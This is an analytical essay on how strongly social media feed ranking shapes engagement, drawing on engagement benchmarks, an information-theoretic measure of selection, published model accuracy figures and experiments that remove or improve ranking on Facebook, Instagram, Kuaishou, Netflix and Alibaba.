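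Narayanan therefore blames neither the algorithm alone nor the users alone. Feeds learn from what people respond to, and people change what they post when they see what does well. American politicians became less civil on Twitter because uncivil posts got more attention. Such effects are *emergent*, meaning they come from many parts interacting and may not resemble what any part does alone. Adding a road, for example, can slow a city's traffic.

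Engineers have little control over effects like these. Narayanan argues that Facebook's 2018 formula for "meaningful social interactions" spread outrage when the company had wanted more posts from friends and family, and that the 2020 fix may have backfired too. The fix kept the high weight on comments, which divisive posts reliably attract. If that is right, a feed can greatly influence public life without being good at moving it toward any chosen outcome. In Russell's view, by contrast, the outcome is bad because the algorithm is good at achieving the objective it was built for.

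### What a 1% engagement rate shows

The low engagement rates are weaker evidence than they look, partly because they don't all measure the same thing. *Performance Benchmarks for TikTok in 2022* (Cucu, 2022), the study by the analytics company Socialinsider that the TikTok figure comes from, explains that TikTok's rate divides interactions by views, whereas the usual rate for Facebook and Instagram divides them by followers. Suppose an account has 10,000 followers, 2,000 people see a post and 100 of them respond. The engagement rate is 5% by views and 1% by followers, so the choice of denominator alone could produce a gap as large as the one between TikTok and the other platforms.

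TikTok still leads when the denominator is the same. Socialinsider's *2026 Social Media Benchmarks* (2026) divides by followers throughout and gives 2025 rates of 3.70% for TikTok, 0.48% for Instagram, 0.15% for Facebook and 0.12% for X. But these rates don't measure how likely a person is to respond to a post they've been shown. A TikTok video may reach many people who don't follow the account, which raises its rate by followers, while a Facebook post may reach only a few of the account's followers. The report's other averages can't be used to work out that likelihood either, because dividing average likes on TikTok by average views would mean that 54% of views led to a like, which is hardly believable.

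These rates also count watching a whole video without tapping anything as a failure, even though the platform may have been trying to maximize watch time. And people vary in how freely they give likes. Someone who likes one in fifty of the posts they enjoy would produce a like rate of 2% even on a perfect feed.

Even a well-measured engagement rate doesn't show how much selection a feed applies unless it is compared with the rate for randomly chosen posts. If users would engage with 0.9% of random posts, a feed that gets 1% has barely raised the rate. If they would engage with 0.002%, the same feed has multiplied the rate by 500.

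Few companies publish what happens when they show people randomly chosen items. One that has is the Japanese fashion shop ZOZOTOWN, whose data Saito and colleagues released for testing algorithms in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020). For seven days, the shop showed some visitors items drawn at random from a set of 80. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (2026) reports that these visitors clicked on about 0.35% of the items in the first position, while *Quick-Draw Bandits* (2025) reports 0.48% for the randomly chosen items in its evaluation.

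A feed's 1% is more impressive than it looks next to these figures, because the shop was choosing from only 80 items, all of them fashion, for people already looking at clothes. A random post from a global platform would usually be a much worse fit. Suppose a user can understand the language of one video in 20, cares about the topic of one in 50 of those, and responds to 2% of what remains. Random choice would then get a response rate of 0.002%.

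Researchers can measure how strong ranking is on a live feed. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Kuaishou in which the system occasionally replaced a recommended video with a random one, without telling the user. The researchers removed advertisements and other spam, then drew the random videos from a pool of 7,583. Over about two weeks, 27,285 users were shown random videos nearly 1.2 million times, or about 43 times each. The system recorded 12 kinds of response, including likes and viewing time, so researchers can compare how the same people reacted to random and recommended videos. The pool covers only part of the platform, and the data lean towards heavy users because Gao and colleagues kept only users who had seen at least ten random videos.

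A large advantage over random choice wouldn't prove Russell right, though. In the invented case, filtering by language would raise the rate 20-fold and filtering by topic another 50-fold, and neither requires much insight into a person. Together they would take the rate to 2%, above the ranked feed's 1%, so a crude filter could beat a feed that is 500 times better than chance. Ranking's influence depends on how much it adds to simple alternatives, such as showing recent posts from accounts the user follows.

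The offline tests at Kuaishou give better evidence on individual prediction. The best AUC in the main business setting was about 0.8, which is far better than guessing but still means that about one pair of items in five is in the wrong order. Narayanan's claim that feeds predict individuals imperfectly therefore holds up. But the engagement rate isn't a good measure of how imperfect those predictions are, and it can't show that selection is weak.

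### Fast scores and slow goals

Using a single measure of a feed's strength may be a mistake, because a feed could be very strong on one outcome and weak on another. Economists have traditionally inferred what people value from what they choose, which would make a click good evidence that someone wanted the item. Behavioural economists are more doubtful, because people often choose on impulse. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan have modelled users whose impulses conflict with their considered wishes. Milli and colleagues, who study platforms, also recognise that actions and values can differ, and ask how accurately each action reflects what a user values.

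Narayanan describes a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor recommending a flu shot because she doesn't fit the stereotype of a doctor, then lingers on an angry video and later regrets watching it. The platform records both responses within seconds, but it doesn't record the regret or whether the user gets flu.

The argument for a split between fast and slow outcomes builds on the slow-feedback bottleneck, which has largely disappeared for clicks and viewing time but remains for results that take months. If fast responses are also an unreliable guide to slow results, a feed can be extremely good at getting clicks but have no special ability to improve people's lives or keep them satisfied for years.

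Narayanan illustrates the difficulty with four reasons why someone might quit an app.

| Why the user quits | When the problem appears | How a platform could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The posts are dull | Seconds | Clicks and viewing time |
| The posts are absorbing but leave the user feeling bad | Hours or days | An A/B test of how many people return |
| The app has brought no lasting benefit | Months | A very long A/B test |
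| The user thinks the app harms society | No fixed time | No A/B test would work |

An A/B test can't detect the last problem because it only measures differences between two groups. If a feed damages an election, people in both groups live with the result, so they may be equally likely to quit.

Long tests can overturn the results of short ones. Facebook found that sending more notifications increased engagement at first but reduced it over a year, so a company that stopped the test after two weeks would have kept the wrong version.

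How much weaker selection becomes depends on how many tests a platform can run. The service with 320 million users from the earlier example could run ten large tests at once on separate people. It could complete 260 two-week tests a year but only 20 six-month tests, and with the longer tests engineers could build on the results only twice a year.

Platforms still have some advantage in selecting for slow outcomes. If they are willing to wait, they can measure the effect of a single deliberate change very precisely, and 20 randomized tests a year with 32 million people in each would be an extraordinary resource in medicine or education. But for slow outcomes they can't make the long series of quick corrections that makes them so good at getting clicks.

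They must also be willing to act on what they find. Facebook once surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to demote the bad ones. The model worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company introduced a weaker version. Facebook had a measure of something other than engagement but relied on it less when the two conflicted.

An engineer at Netflix challenged the distinction in the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay. Netflix earns money from subscriptions, so it has a reason to care whether people think the service is worth paying for, not only whether they watch. Viewers say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows. The engineer asked what it would reveal about viewers' true preference if Netflix gave them what they say they want and more of them cancelled. Another commenter had been trying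 to turn off YouTube's recommendations, which kept them on the site longer than they wanted.

Subscriptions give a company a slower and more considered signal than clicks. But a cancellation follows months of recommendations and doesn't show which ones were at fault, so it is of little use for training a ranking model. A feed funded by advertising lacks even this signal, because its users have no monthly subscription to renew or cancel.

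### Where the views part

Four questions separate these positions, and evidence can bear on each of them.

1. How much does ranking change what people do? Russell needs an effect large enough to alter a country's politics, while Vendrov and Nixon need only a small one across billions of hours. Narayanan would expect ranking to change which posts spread more than it changes any one reader. The most direct test is to take ranking away from some users and see what happens.

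2. Do the gains run out? Russell expects a more intelligent algorithm to have far more influence. If people are as unpredictable as Narayanan thinks, better models will approach a limit, and each improvement will add less than the one before.

3. Do fast scores track slow goals? If clicks and viewing time closely follow what people value months later, then a platform that selects for the first also selects for the second, and Vendrov and Nixon's case loses its main premise. If the two come apart, more powerful ranking could leave users no better off, or worse off.

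4. Does the loop alter the people who score it? Russell's argument depends on preference shift, which researchers have since studied in formal models. Narayanan's politicians changed what they posted in order to get attention, but that doesn't show that their readers came to want anything different. If readers do change, a feed's score can rise even though the feed has become no better at giving people what they originally wanted.

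## Calculating how much selection a feed applies

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a general way to compare a result with random choice. The measure starts with the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the goal in question, as the one achieved. This fraction is the chance that a random choice would have done at least as well, and the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal gives the measure in bits.

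*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) illustrates this with the second-best outcome out of eight. Two of the eight are at least that good, so a random choice would do at least as well a quarter of the time, which counts as 2 bits. Each further bit halves the chance that a random choice would do as well.

If a post picked at random from the candidate pool has probability p of being at least as good as the one the feed chose, the feed has applied log₂(1/p) *bits of selection*. The size of the pool limits how many bits any ranking method can apply. The maximum, reached by choosing the best post, is about 10 bits for a pool of 1,000 posts and about 20 for a pool of a million.

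A feed reaches the ceiling only if it finds the post the user would respond to best. But it chooses the post with the highest score, which is a prediction. The selection it realizes depends on how the user actually responds to that post, and can fall far below the ceiling.

Each stage of the pipeline also has its own ceiling. Cutting a billion posts to 500 candidates keeps one post in two million, so the ceiling is about 21 bits. Choosing one of those 500 has a ceiling of about 9 bits. The early stages, where platforms use their crudest models, therefore account for about 70% of the possible selection.

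### The best of a million posts

Suppose one user's true responses to a million posts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the model's scores do too. This is an idealization, since real responses are less tidy. Suppose also that the scores and responses have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means the scores predict the responses perfectly.

The highest of a million normally distributed scores is on average 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. If scores and responses have a correlation of 0.3, the expected response to the top-scoring post is 0.3 times as far above the mean, or 1.46 standard deviations. About 7.2% of the posts in the pool would get a response at least that high, so choosing this post applies 3.8 bits of selection.

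The chosen post has outscored 999,999 others, yet the user would have liked about one post in 14 just as much. This is because a very high score usually reflects both a good post and a prediction error in the post's favour, and picking the highest score selects for both. The 3.8 bits describe an average pick, but about 6% of the time the top-scored post would be worse for the user than the average post in the pool.

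The same calculation for other pools and correlations gives the following results.

| Posts in the pool | Ceiling | Realized, correlation 0.3 | Realized, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 2.6 bits | 5.3 bits |
| 1 million | 20 bits | 3.8 bits | 9.1 bits |
| 1 billion | 30 bits | 4.9 bits | 12.9 bits |

With a correlation of 0.3, expanding the pool from a million posts to a billion raises the ceiling by 10 bits but realized selection by only about one bit. Doubling the correlation to 0.6 while keeping the pool at a million posts raises realized selection by more than five bits. To get the same improvement at a correlation of 0.3, the platform would need a pool of about five billion trillion posts.

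These numbers follow a rule of thumb that, far out on a bell curve, the number of bits grows roughly with the square of the distance from the mean. With a correlation of 0.3, the distance is 0.3 times what it would be with perfect scores, so each doubling of the pool adds about 0.3², or 0.09, bits instead of a whole bit. With a correlation of 0.6, each doubling adds about 0.36 bits. A larger pool therefore adds much more selection on a platform that already predicts well.

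Recorded responses help a feed mainly by making its scores follow users' true responses more closely. They don't add posts to the pool, but in this example more accurate scores matter far more than a larger pool. A platform with an enormous pool and mediocre predictions may therefore apply less selection than a good bookshop assistant choosing from a thousand titles.

### How much information the responses carry

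A yes-or-no response carries at most one bit of information on average, and only when both answers are equally likely. Most engagement is much rarer. If a user likes 1% of posts, a like is surprising and carries 6.6 bits, but it happens once in 100 showings. Each of the other 99 showings carries about 0.014 bits, because the platform could have guessed the answer. The average is 0.08 bits per showing, or 0.29 bits for an action with a 5% rate.

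Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) say in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* that large recommenders handle tens of billions of user actions a day. If 10 billion actions came from 1% of showings, there were a trillion showings, and the responses carried at most 80 billion bits, which is 10 gigabytes, or about two high-definition films. At a 5% rate, 10 billion actions would take only 200 billion showings and carry about 57 billion bits, so the total number of bits doesn't depend much on which rate is right.

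Video platforms can learn more from each showing because they also record how long people watch. *RankMixer* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, collects trillions of ranking records a day. The training data include whether a user finished a video or quickly skipped it. If users finished half the videos, each record could carry one bit of information, and a trillion records would hold 125 gigabytes.

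These totals greatly overstate what a model learns, mostly because much of the information in a response is about chance events. If someone skips a video because the doorbell rang, the skip adds to the total but reveals nothing about the video or the viewer. For example, measuring a 1% response rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point takes 10,000 showings, and the responses carry up to 808 bits. The resulting measurement is one of about a thousand possible values between 0% and 100%, so recording it takes only 10 bits.

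Responses also repeat each other. The ten-thousandth fan to finish a singer's new video adds little to what the first thousand revealed, and some of what the model learned from last week's news is useless this week. Ten times as much data therefore gives a platform less than ten times as much information about its users.

Fitted curves for real recommenders show these diminishing returns. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* that prediction error usually follows a power law in the size of the model and its training data. Under a power law, each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage, so a platform must keep doubling its data to keep improving at that rate.

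### What published accuracy figures show

Companies rarely publish a correlation between scores and responses. They usually publish AUC, which at Kuaishou was about 0.8 in the main business setting, or a measure called *normalized entropy* (NE). NE starts from the log loss, a penalty that is small when the model gave a high probability to what happened and large when it was confidently wrong. It then compares the model with one that ignores both the user and the post:

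NE = average log loss of the model ÷ average log loss from always predicting the overall response rate

A perfect model has an NE of 0, and a model that always predicts the overall response rate has an NE of 1. An NE of 0.75 means the model has removed a quarter of the uncertainty about the responses. *Kunlun* (2026) points out that NE, unlike AUC, penalizes probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

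The measures vary widely between platforms and between actions on the same platform. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* gives NEs for two kinds of response on one industrial system. *Towards Efficient Whole Page Ranking with One-Pass Inference* (2026) reports both measures for public datasets, including KuaiRand, the Kuaishou dataset with randomly inserted videos.

| Source | What the model predicted | AUC | NE |
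|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, original model | Finishing a video on Douyin | 0.855 | |
| Zhu and colleagues, original model | Quickly skipping a video on Douyin | 0.812 | |
| *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, new model | Main engagement action | | 0.485 |
| *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, new model | Main consumption action | | 0.765 |
| *Towards Efficient Whole Page Ranking with One-Pass Inference* | Responses in KuaiRand | 0.619 | 0.970 |
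| *Towards Efficient Whole Page Ranking with One-Pass Inference* | Responses in RL4RS | 0.836 | 0.742 |

The model in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* removed about 52% of the uncertainty about the main engagement action but only 24% for the main consumption action. On KuaiRand, it removed 3%. *UniRank* (2026) compared 15 ranking models on several datasets and found that the choice of data could matter much more than the choice of model. Every model had an AUC between 0.931 and 0.936 on one set of clicks, and between 0.600 and 0.652 on another.

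Engineers at large platforms work with much smaller differences. *SlimPer* (2026) treats an NE improvement of about 0.03% as significant for Instagram's final ranking stage, and *WHALE* (Cai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 0.05% as a noticeable win on a short-video platform. Large improvements take a lot of computation. The curve that *Actions Speak Louder than Words* fits to its own models implies that a thousandfold increase in training computation lowers NE from about 0.51 to 0.48, which raises the share of uncertainty removed from 49% to 52%.

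#### Predicting people and predicting posts

Some of this accuracy doesn't help with ranking. A model can get a good AUC or NE by predicting which users respond often, but ranking a feed means comparing posts for one user.

Suppose half of an app's users like 10% of everything they see and the other half like 0.1%. A model that predicts likes only from a user's group would have an AUC of 0.76 and remove 17% of the uncertainty as measured by NE. But it would give every post in a user's pool the same score, so its feed would be no better than random.

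Zhu and colleagues deal with this by also reporting a per-user AUC, which compares only items shown to the same person. On Douyin it was 0.827 for finishing a video, not far below the ordinary AUC of 0.855. The gap was larger for skipping, at 0.729 compared with 0.812, so more of the model's apparent accuracy in predicting skips came from differences in how often users skip. A model with more than 120 times as many parameters raised the ordinary AUC for finishing by a little under 0.01.

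#### From AUC to bits

Even a per-user AUC doesn't correspond to a single correlation, because the conversion depends on how often people respond. If a user's responses to posts follow a bell curve, as in the example, and the user taps whenever a response passes a fixed threshold, the two correlations used earlier would produce these AUCs.

| Correlation | AUC if the user taps on half the posts | AUC if the user taps on 1% |
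|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

An AUC of 0.78 would mean a correlation of 0.6 for the common action but about 0.39 for the rare one. With a million posts to choose from, the feed would apply 9 bits of selection for the common action and 5 for the rare one.

If Douyin's users finished half their videos and skipped half, its per-user AUCs would correspond to correlations of about 0.7 for finishing and 0.5 for skipping. Choosing from a million videos would then apply about 11 bits of selection for finishing and 7 for skipping. By this estimate, the feed's predictions are considerably better than in the 0.3 example, but the selection is still well below the 20-bit maximum.

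These conversions could be wrong in either direction, because the accuracy tests use videos that Douyin had already chosen to show. The tests leave out easy rejections, such as videos in a language the user doesn't understand, so the model may be better at sorting the whole pool than its AUC suggests. They also leave out kinds of video that the user has never been shown, where the model has little data and may be worse.

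AUC also averages over all pairs of items, whereas a feed depends on the few with the highest scores. The normal model assumes that predictions stay equally reliable nearly five standard deviations above the mean. If a few poor posts get greatly inflated scores, they will take the top places in a million-post ranking while hardly affecting the AUC. The published figures are good evidence that feeds predict far better than chance, but they don't determine the number of bits to within a factor of two.

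### What a number of bits cannot show

Bits depend on rank, so they don't show whether any post in the pool stands out. Suppose the average post has a 5% chance of a response. A post 1.46 standard deviations above the mean has a 5.15% chance if the standard deviation is 0.1 percentage points, and a 6.5% chance if it is one percentage point. Selecting that post takes 3.8 bits in either pool, but in the first hardly anyone would notice the difference. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the same criticism of the general measure, which ignores how much better one outcome is than another.

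The same number of bits raises appeal more when the pool contains a few extraordinary posts. Suppose the logarithm of a post's appeal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At a correlation of 0.3, the pick from a million posts would then have 4.3 times the appeal of the median post, and the pick from a billion would have 6.2 times. At a correlation of 0.6, the pick from a million would have about 18 times the median appeal. The extra bit from the larger pool is worth having in this case, which matters when software can generate new posts cheaply.

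The number of bits doesn't measure whether the target is worth hitting, because Yudkowsky's definition takes the ranking of outcomes as given. A feed that always showed the post with the shortest title out of a million would achieve the full 20 bits of selection for shortness. If clicks are a poor proxy for what users value, a feed could apply 9 bits of selection for clicks and very little for anything its users care about.

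The number also leaves out how many trials a process needed, as one commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected. If a friend recommends the one film in a thousand that someone likes best, the choice scores the maximum number of bits for a pool of that size, even though the friend ran no A/B tests. Because bits measure only how good a choice was, they can't show that a feed needed its vast supply of responses to make it.

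Changing what counts as an outcome can also easily inflate the total. A random feed has a 7.2% chance of matching one 3.8-bit pick. Its chance of making ten picks in a row that are each at least that good is about one in 270 billion, or 38 bits. A day of scrolling would add up to hundreds of bits, but the feed is no better at choosing a post, and no single response is any stronger.

Finally, the number of bits depends on what the feed is compared with, and without a ranked feed nobody would see a random sample of the world's posts. In the earlier invented example, the crude filter by language and topic kept one video in 1,000, so it would already apply about 10 bits of selection.

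Bits of selection can't be converted into minutes of use or changes of opinion. Someone with half an hour to fill on a train may spend it on the app whether the feed realizes 4 bits or 9. Another person might close the app after two dull posts, so a small improvement in ranking could keep them there all evening. Measuring how much ranking changes what people do requires an experiment.

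## What ranking adds: experiments that remove it and experiments that improve it

A platform can measure what ranking adds by removing it for some users, or by giving some users a better model than the rest. Removing ranking can cut use by a tenth, a fifth or perhaps a half, while a new model on a mature platform usually raises use by a few tenths of a percent. The effects differ so much because removal undoes years of improvements at once and a new model adds only the latest one.

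### Switching ranking off

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told an Australian press briefing in September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when users switch to a chronological feed (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He said this happens because posts from companies, brands and publishers overwhelm the feed. They do so because they post so often. If someone follows 100 friends who each post once a week and 20 brands that each post five times a day, almost nine in ten posts in a chronological feed will come from brands.

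Mosseri had a strong interest in the claim. *Australia targets big tech with algorithm opt-out bill* (Reynoso, 2026) reports that two days earlier the Australian government had announced "My Feed, My Way", a plan under which Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms would have to let users opt out of algorithmic recommendations or risk heavy fines. A platform that opposes such a law has a reason to make the alternative sound bad. But lower engagement is an odd thing to warn these legislators about because, as Constantin points out, they regard engagement and time on the platform as the harm, so a 50% fall is roughly what they hope for.

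The figure is also the top of a range, and the average could be much lower. Its meaning also depends on whether Instagram picked the users at random or observed those who chose to switch. People who look for a chronological option may already be tired of the app, in which case some of them would have used it less anyway.

A randomized experiment avoids that problem. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment with consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. Some users got a chronological feed, and the others kept the usual ranked one.

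People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active. On Facebook, participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. On Instagram, the figures were 107% and 84%. Switching ranking off cut time by about 21% on Facebook (from 1.73 to 1.37 times the average) and by about 11% on Instagram. Participants used the apps much more than most people do, so the effect on a typical user could be different.

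The 11% for Instagram is far below Mosseri's 50%, likely because the ranking system's role has grown. In 2020 Instagram's feed consisted mostly of posts from accounts the user followed, and a chronological feed showed much the same posts in a different order. By 2026 the ranking system also supplied many posts from strangers. If switching to a chronological feed removes those posts too, users lose content as well as the ranked order. "Engagement" may also have meant likes and comments, which need not fall by the same percentage as time spent.

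Guess and colleagues also found that the chronological feed showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, it showed them less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. These changes did not significantly affect participants' polarization on issues, feelings about the opposing party, political knowledge or other main attitudes. An independent experiment on X did find a shift in political opinions, according to PsyPost's *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*.

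These results fit Narayanan's account better than Russell's, at least over three months. Ranking clearly affected how long people stayed and which posts they saw, but had little detectable effect on what they believed. Russell could reply that the participants had already used ranked feeds for years, so any change in their opinions might have happened before the study and might take more than three months to reverse.

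The experiment also changed the feed for only a small share of users. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that it couldn't capture how ranking changes what people post. The friends, politicians and publishers that participants followed kept writing for an audience with ranked feeds. A law that led millions of people to switch would also change those writers' incentives. People might leave in greater numbers than the experiment suggests if less rewarding content came to dominate, or the feed might improve if brands found that posting ten times a day only annoyed their followers.

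Competition also affects the result. If Instagram's feed loses its ranking and becomes duller, people can switch to TikTok, where the feed is still ranked, and the fall in Instagram use includes those who do. A law that applied to every large platform might produce a smaller fall on each.

### What takes the place of ranking

The measured effect of removing ranking depends heavily on what replaces it. A chronological feed still uses a lot of information about the user, because it shows only posts from accounts that the user chose to follow. A popularity-based feed ignores those choices but uses everyone else's behaviour to find posts with broad appeal, while a random feed uses neither the user's choices nor other people's behaviour.

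Suppose people respond to 60 of every 1,000 items in a ranked feed, and researchers try three replacements. The numbers here are invented.

| Feed | Responses per 1,000 items | Fall from the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 60 | |
| Most popular items | 48 | 20% |
| Chronological | 36 | 40% |
| Random | 0.6 | 99% |

The ranked feed is the same in every row, but depending on which replacement it is compared with, it could be said to add a quarter to engagement, add two thirds or multiply it by 100. The order of the replacements could also differ between apps. On an app that people use to follow close friends, a chronological feed might easily do better than a list of the world's most popular posts.

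*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Netflix viewing would fall by 12% if the service recommended films and series by overall popularity instead of personalizing its recommendations. The estimate comes from a statistical model of how viewers choose, rather than an experiment that switched the recommender off. The model uses accidental variation in what the recommender had shown to separate a title's own appeal from the effect of recommending it.

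They also estimated that viewing would fall by only 4% if the system went back to matrix factorization, an older method that represents each viewer and each title by a short list of numbers and predicts interest from how well the two lists match. If the current system produces 100 hours of viewing, matrix factorization would produce 96 and recommending by popularity would produce 88. The older method therefore accounts for eight of the twelve hours that personalization adds, and more recent improvements account for the other four. Titles of middling popularity gained most from recommendations, which makes sense because viewers find the biggest hits without help and very few people want the most obscure titles.

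A 12% fall is small compared with the effect of a field experiment at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2023) stopped Alibaba's homepage recommendations from using personal data for about 556,000 randomly chosen customers. The algorithm then showed these customers a narrower range of products. Clicks, browsing and purchases all fell very sharply, and small merchants with specialized products suffered more than others.

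The size of the catalogue may explain much of the difference. Netflix has thousands of titles, and a hit series can appeal to a large share of its subscribers. Alibaba sells a vast number of products, and any one customer has no use for most of them. A popular phone charger is a poor recommendation to someone who wants a child's raincoat. Social media feeds resemble Alibaba more than Netflix, because they also choose from enormous pools in which most items suit few people. But Alibaba's customers could still search for the raincoat, so the loss on the homepage was larger than the loss to the whole business.

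Ranking looks most effective when compared with random selection, but platforms hardly ever give anyone a wholly random feed. In the Kuaishou experiment described earlier, random videos replaced only an occasional recommendation. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a random video among recommended ones, but not how long they would keep scrolling if every video were random, though most would probably close the app within minutes.

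Comparing ranked feeds with chronological ones is the most useful way to measure ranking's influence on people's lives, because a chronological feed is the alternative that platforms have offered and that legislators want to require. The weakness of this comparison is that the quality of a chronological feed depends on whom the user follows. It may be nearly as good as a ranked feed for somebody who follows 30 close friends, but it is empty for somebody who follows nobody.

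### How much a better model adds

On its July 2026 earnings call, Meta said that its largest ranking release to date for Reels, Instagram's short videos, raised the number of sessions on Instagram by 15 basis points (0.15%). The release combined faster computation with a new architecture that used more of each user's history. A session is one visit to the app, so for someone who opens Instagram ten times a day, the increase means one extra visit about every 67 days.

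A change this tiny for each person adds up to a large one for the company. Meta reported that Instagram had reached two billion daily users. If each visited ten times a day, a 0.15% increase would add 30 million visits a day.

Three months later the company reported a gain that sounds much bigger. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*, quotes Susan Li as saying that the third-quarter relevance launches had increased time spent on Reels by over 4%. Contributors included a model that ranks a sequence of Reels together instead of scoring each one separately, and richer data on how people watched.

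The 4% is not directly comparable with the 0.15%, because it combines a quarter's launches and measures time on Reels, while the earlier figure measures the effect of one launch on visits to the whole app. If people spend half their Instagram time on Reels, 4% more time there adds 2% to their total, or less if they would otherwise have spent some of the extra minutes on Stories or messages.

Younger products can improve faster. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Li said that one quarter's ranking changes had raised time spent on Threads, the company's rival to X, by 10%. Zuckerberg credited better recommendations with a 5% increase in time spent on Facebook in the same quarter. Threads was about two years old, and its engineers presumably still had simple improvements to make. Facebook's gain is more surprising because it had been ranking its feed since 2006.

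Kuaishou publishes more detail about its experiments than Meta does. In *GEMs*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared a model that could draw on a user's whole history, up to 100,000 interactions, with a control model that used only the latest 256. The average user had about 14,500 interactions, more than 50 times as many as the control model used. Each model served 5% of users for seven days.

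Total time in the main Kuaishou app rose by 0.13%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07% to 0.19%. In Kuaishou Lite, a slimmer version of the app, it rose by 0.17%, with an interval from 0.06% to 0.27%. Both intervals exclude zero, but their upper ends are about three or more times their lower ends. They are about as narrow as one could hope for, because with 20 million people in each group (5% of Kuaishou's 400 million daily users) and a standard deviation of time spent equal to its mean, the interval would be expected to extend about 0.06 percentage points either side of the estimate.

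The same change had produced a much larger gain offline. Zhou and colleagues measured how often a shortlist of 1,000 included the video the user went on to interact with, using a version of this measure suited to their model. The figure was 27% with recent history alone and 38% with the full history. They warn that offline improvements don't necessarily carry over to real use, and here an eleven-point gain became 0.13% more time. A shortlist can contain many more suitable videos without benefiting the user much, because the old shortlist already held more good videos than anyone had time to watch.

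Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a different Kuaishou model, *UniFormer*, also for seven days on 5% of traffic. It combines parts that engineers had previously enlarged separately, such as the part that processes a user's history and the part that predicts several kinds of response. In Brazil, where Kuaishou's app is called Kwai, Wang and colleagues compared the candidate pool described earlier, which has separate quotas, with one filled by a single general component.

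| Live test | Time in the app | Time watching videos |
|---|---|---|
| GEMs, Kuaishou | +0.13% | +0.20% |
| GEMs, Kuaishou Lite | +0.17% | +0.35% |
| UniFormer, Kuaishou | +0.10% | +0.73% |
| UniFormer, Kuaishou Lite | +0.26% | +1.11% |
| Multi-Decoder OneRec, Kwai Brazil | +0.37% per device | |

All five figures for time in the app lie between 0.1% and 0.4%. They come from papers that present successful systems, so they overstate the usual result. Most ideas never reach a live test, and in the AgentX experiments described earlier only about one live test in ten led to a launch.

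### Sessions, watch time and app time

The table also shows that how much a model appears to improve engagement depends on which measure a company reports. UniFormer raised watch time in the main app by 0.73%, but app time by only 0.10%.

Watch time and app time can grow at different rates because people also read comments, search and browse profiles in the app. Suppose users spend 100 minutes in the app, 70 of them watching videos. A 0.73% increase in watch time adds 0.51 minutes, but a 0.10% increase in app time adds only 0.10 minutes. The other 0.41 minutes of watching must have replaced other activities in the app. Watching would have replaced some other activity unless it made up less than about 14% of app time, which is hardly plausible for a video app. Most of UniFormer's gain in watch time therefore probably came from time people were already spending in Kuaishou.

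Total watch time can rise because people watch more videos or because they watch each one for longer. In the GEMs test on the main app, total watch time rose by 0.20% and watch time per video by 0.42%, so people must have watched about 0.2% fewer videos. UniFormer increased both the number of videos and the time spent on each. A company that judged its models by the number of videos viewed would have launched UniFormer and rejected GEMs, at least for the main app.

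The number of sessions and the total time spent in an app can move in opposite directions. If a user opens an app ten times a day for three minutes, and after an update opens it five times for eight minutes, sessions halve but daily time rises from 30 minutes to 40. A better feed can hold people longer on each visit, and it can also give them a reason to come back sooner, so the number of sessions might fall or rise.

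Sessions come closer than time spent to measuring habit, which may be why Meta chose them for its headline figure. They show that people returned, whereas time can rise because people stayed for one long video. The Brazilian test counted how many users came back after a given number of days. The increase was 0.12% on the first day, 0.15% on the third and 0.19% on the seventh. If half of users normally remain active on day 7, a 0.19% increase is about one extra person per thousand. The effect seems to grow, but a seven-day test can't show whether it keeps growing, levels off or fades.

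### Adding up small gains

If 50 changes each raise a measure by 0.15% and their effects are independent, together they multiply it by 1.0015⁵⁰, or about 1.078. This 7.8% increase is slightly more than the 7.5% that simple addition would give. About 460 such changes would double the measure.

Gains from separate tests may not add up because two changes can fix the same weakness, and because users sometimes respond to novelty that soon wears off. Companies also launch the versions that did best in testing, which favours results inflated by luck.

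The best check is a *holdout*, a small group of users who keep an old version of the system while everyone else receives the updates. After a year, the difference between the two groups shows the combined effect of all the changes, accounting for any overlap between them. A figure such as Meta's 4% for a quarter's launches is much stronger evidence if it comes from a holdout than if analysts added up the results of separate tests.

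Because gains multiply, many small improvements can also add up to the large effect seen when ranking is removed. Switching to a chronological feed cut time on Facebook by 21%, which means the ranked feed produced about 26% more time than the chronological one. It would take around 156 successive gains of 0.15% to produce that difference. If Mosseri's 50% were typical, the ranked feed would be doubling engagement, which would take the full 460 gains. A company that launches a few dozen improvements a year could reach 156 within several years.

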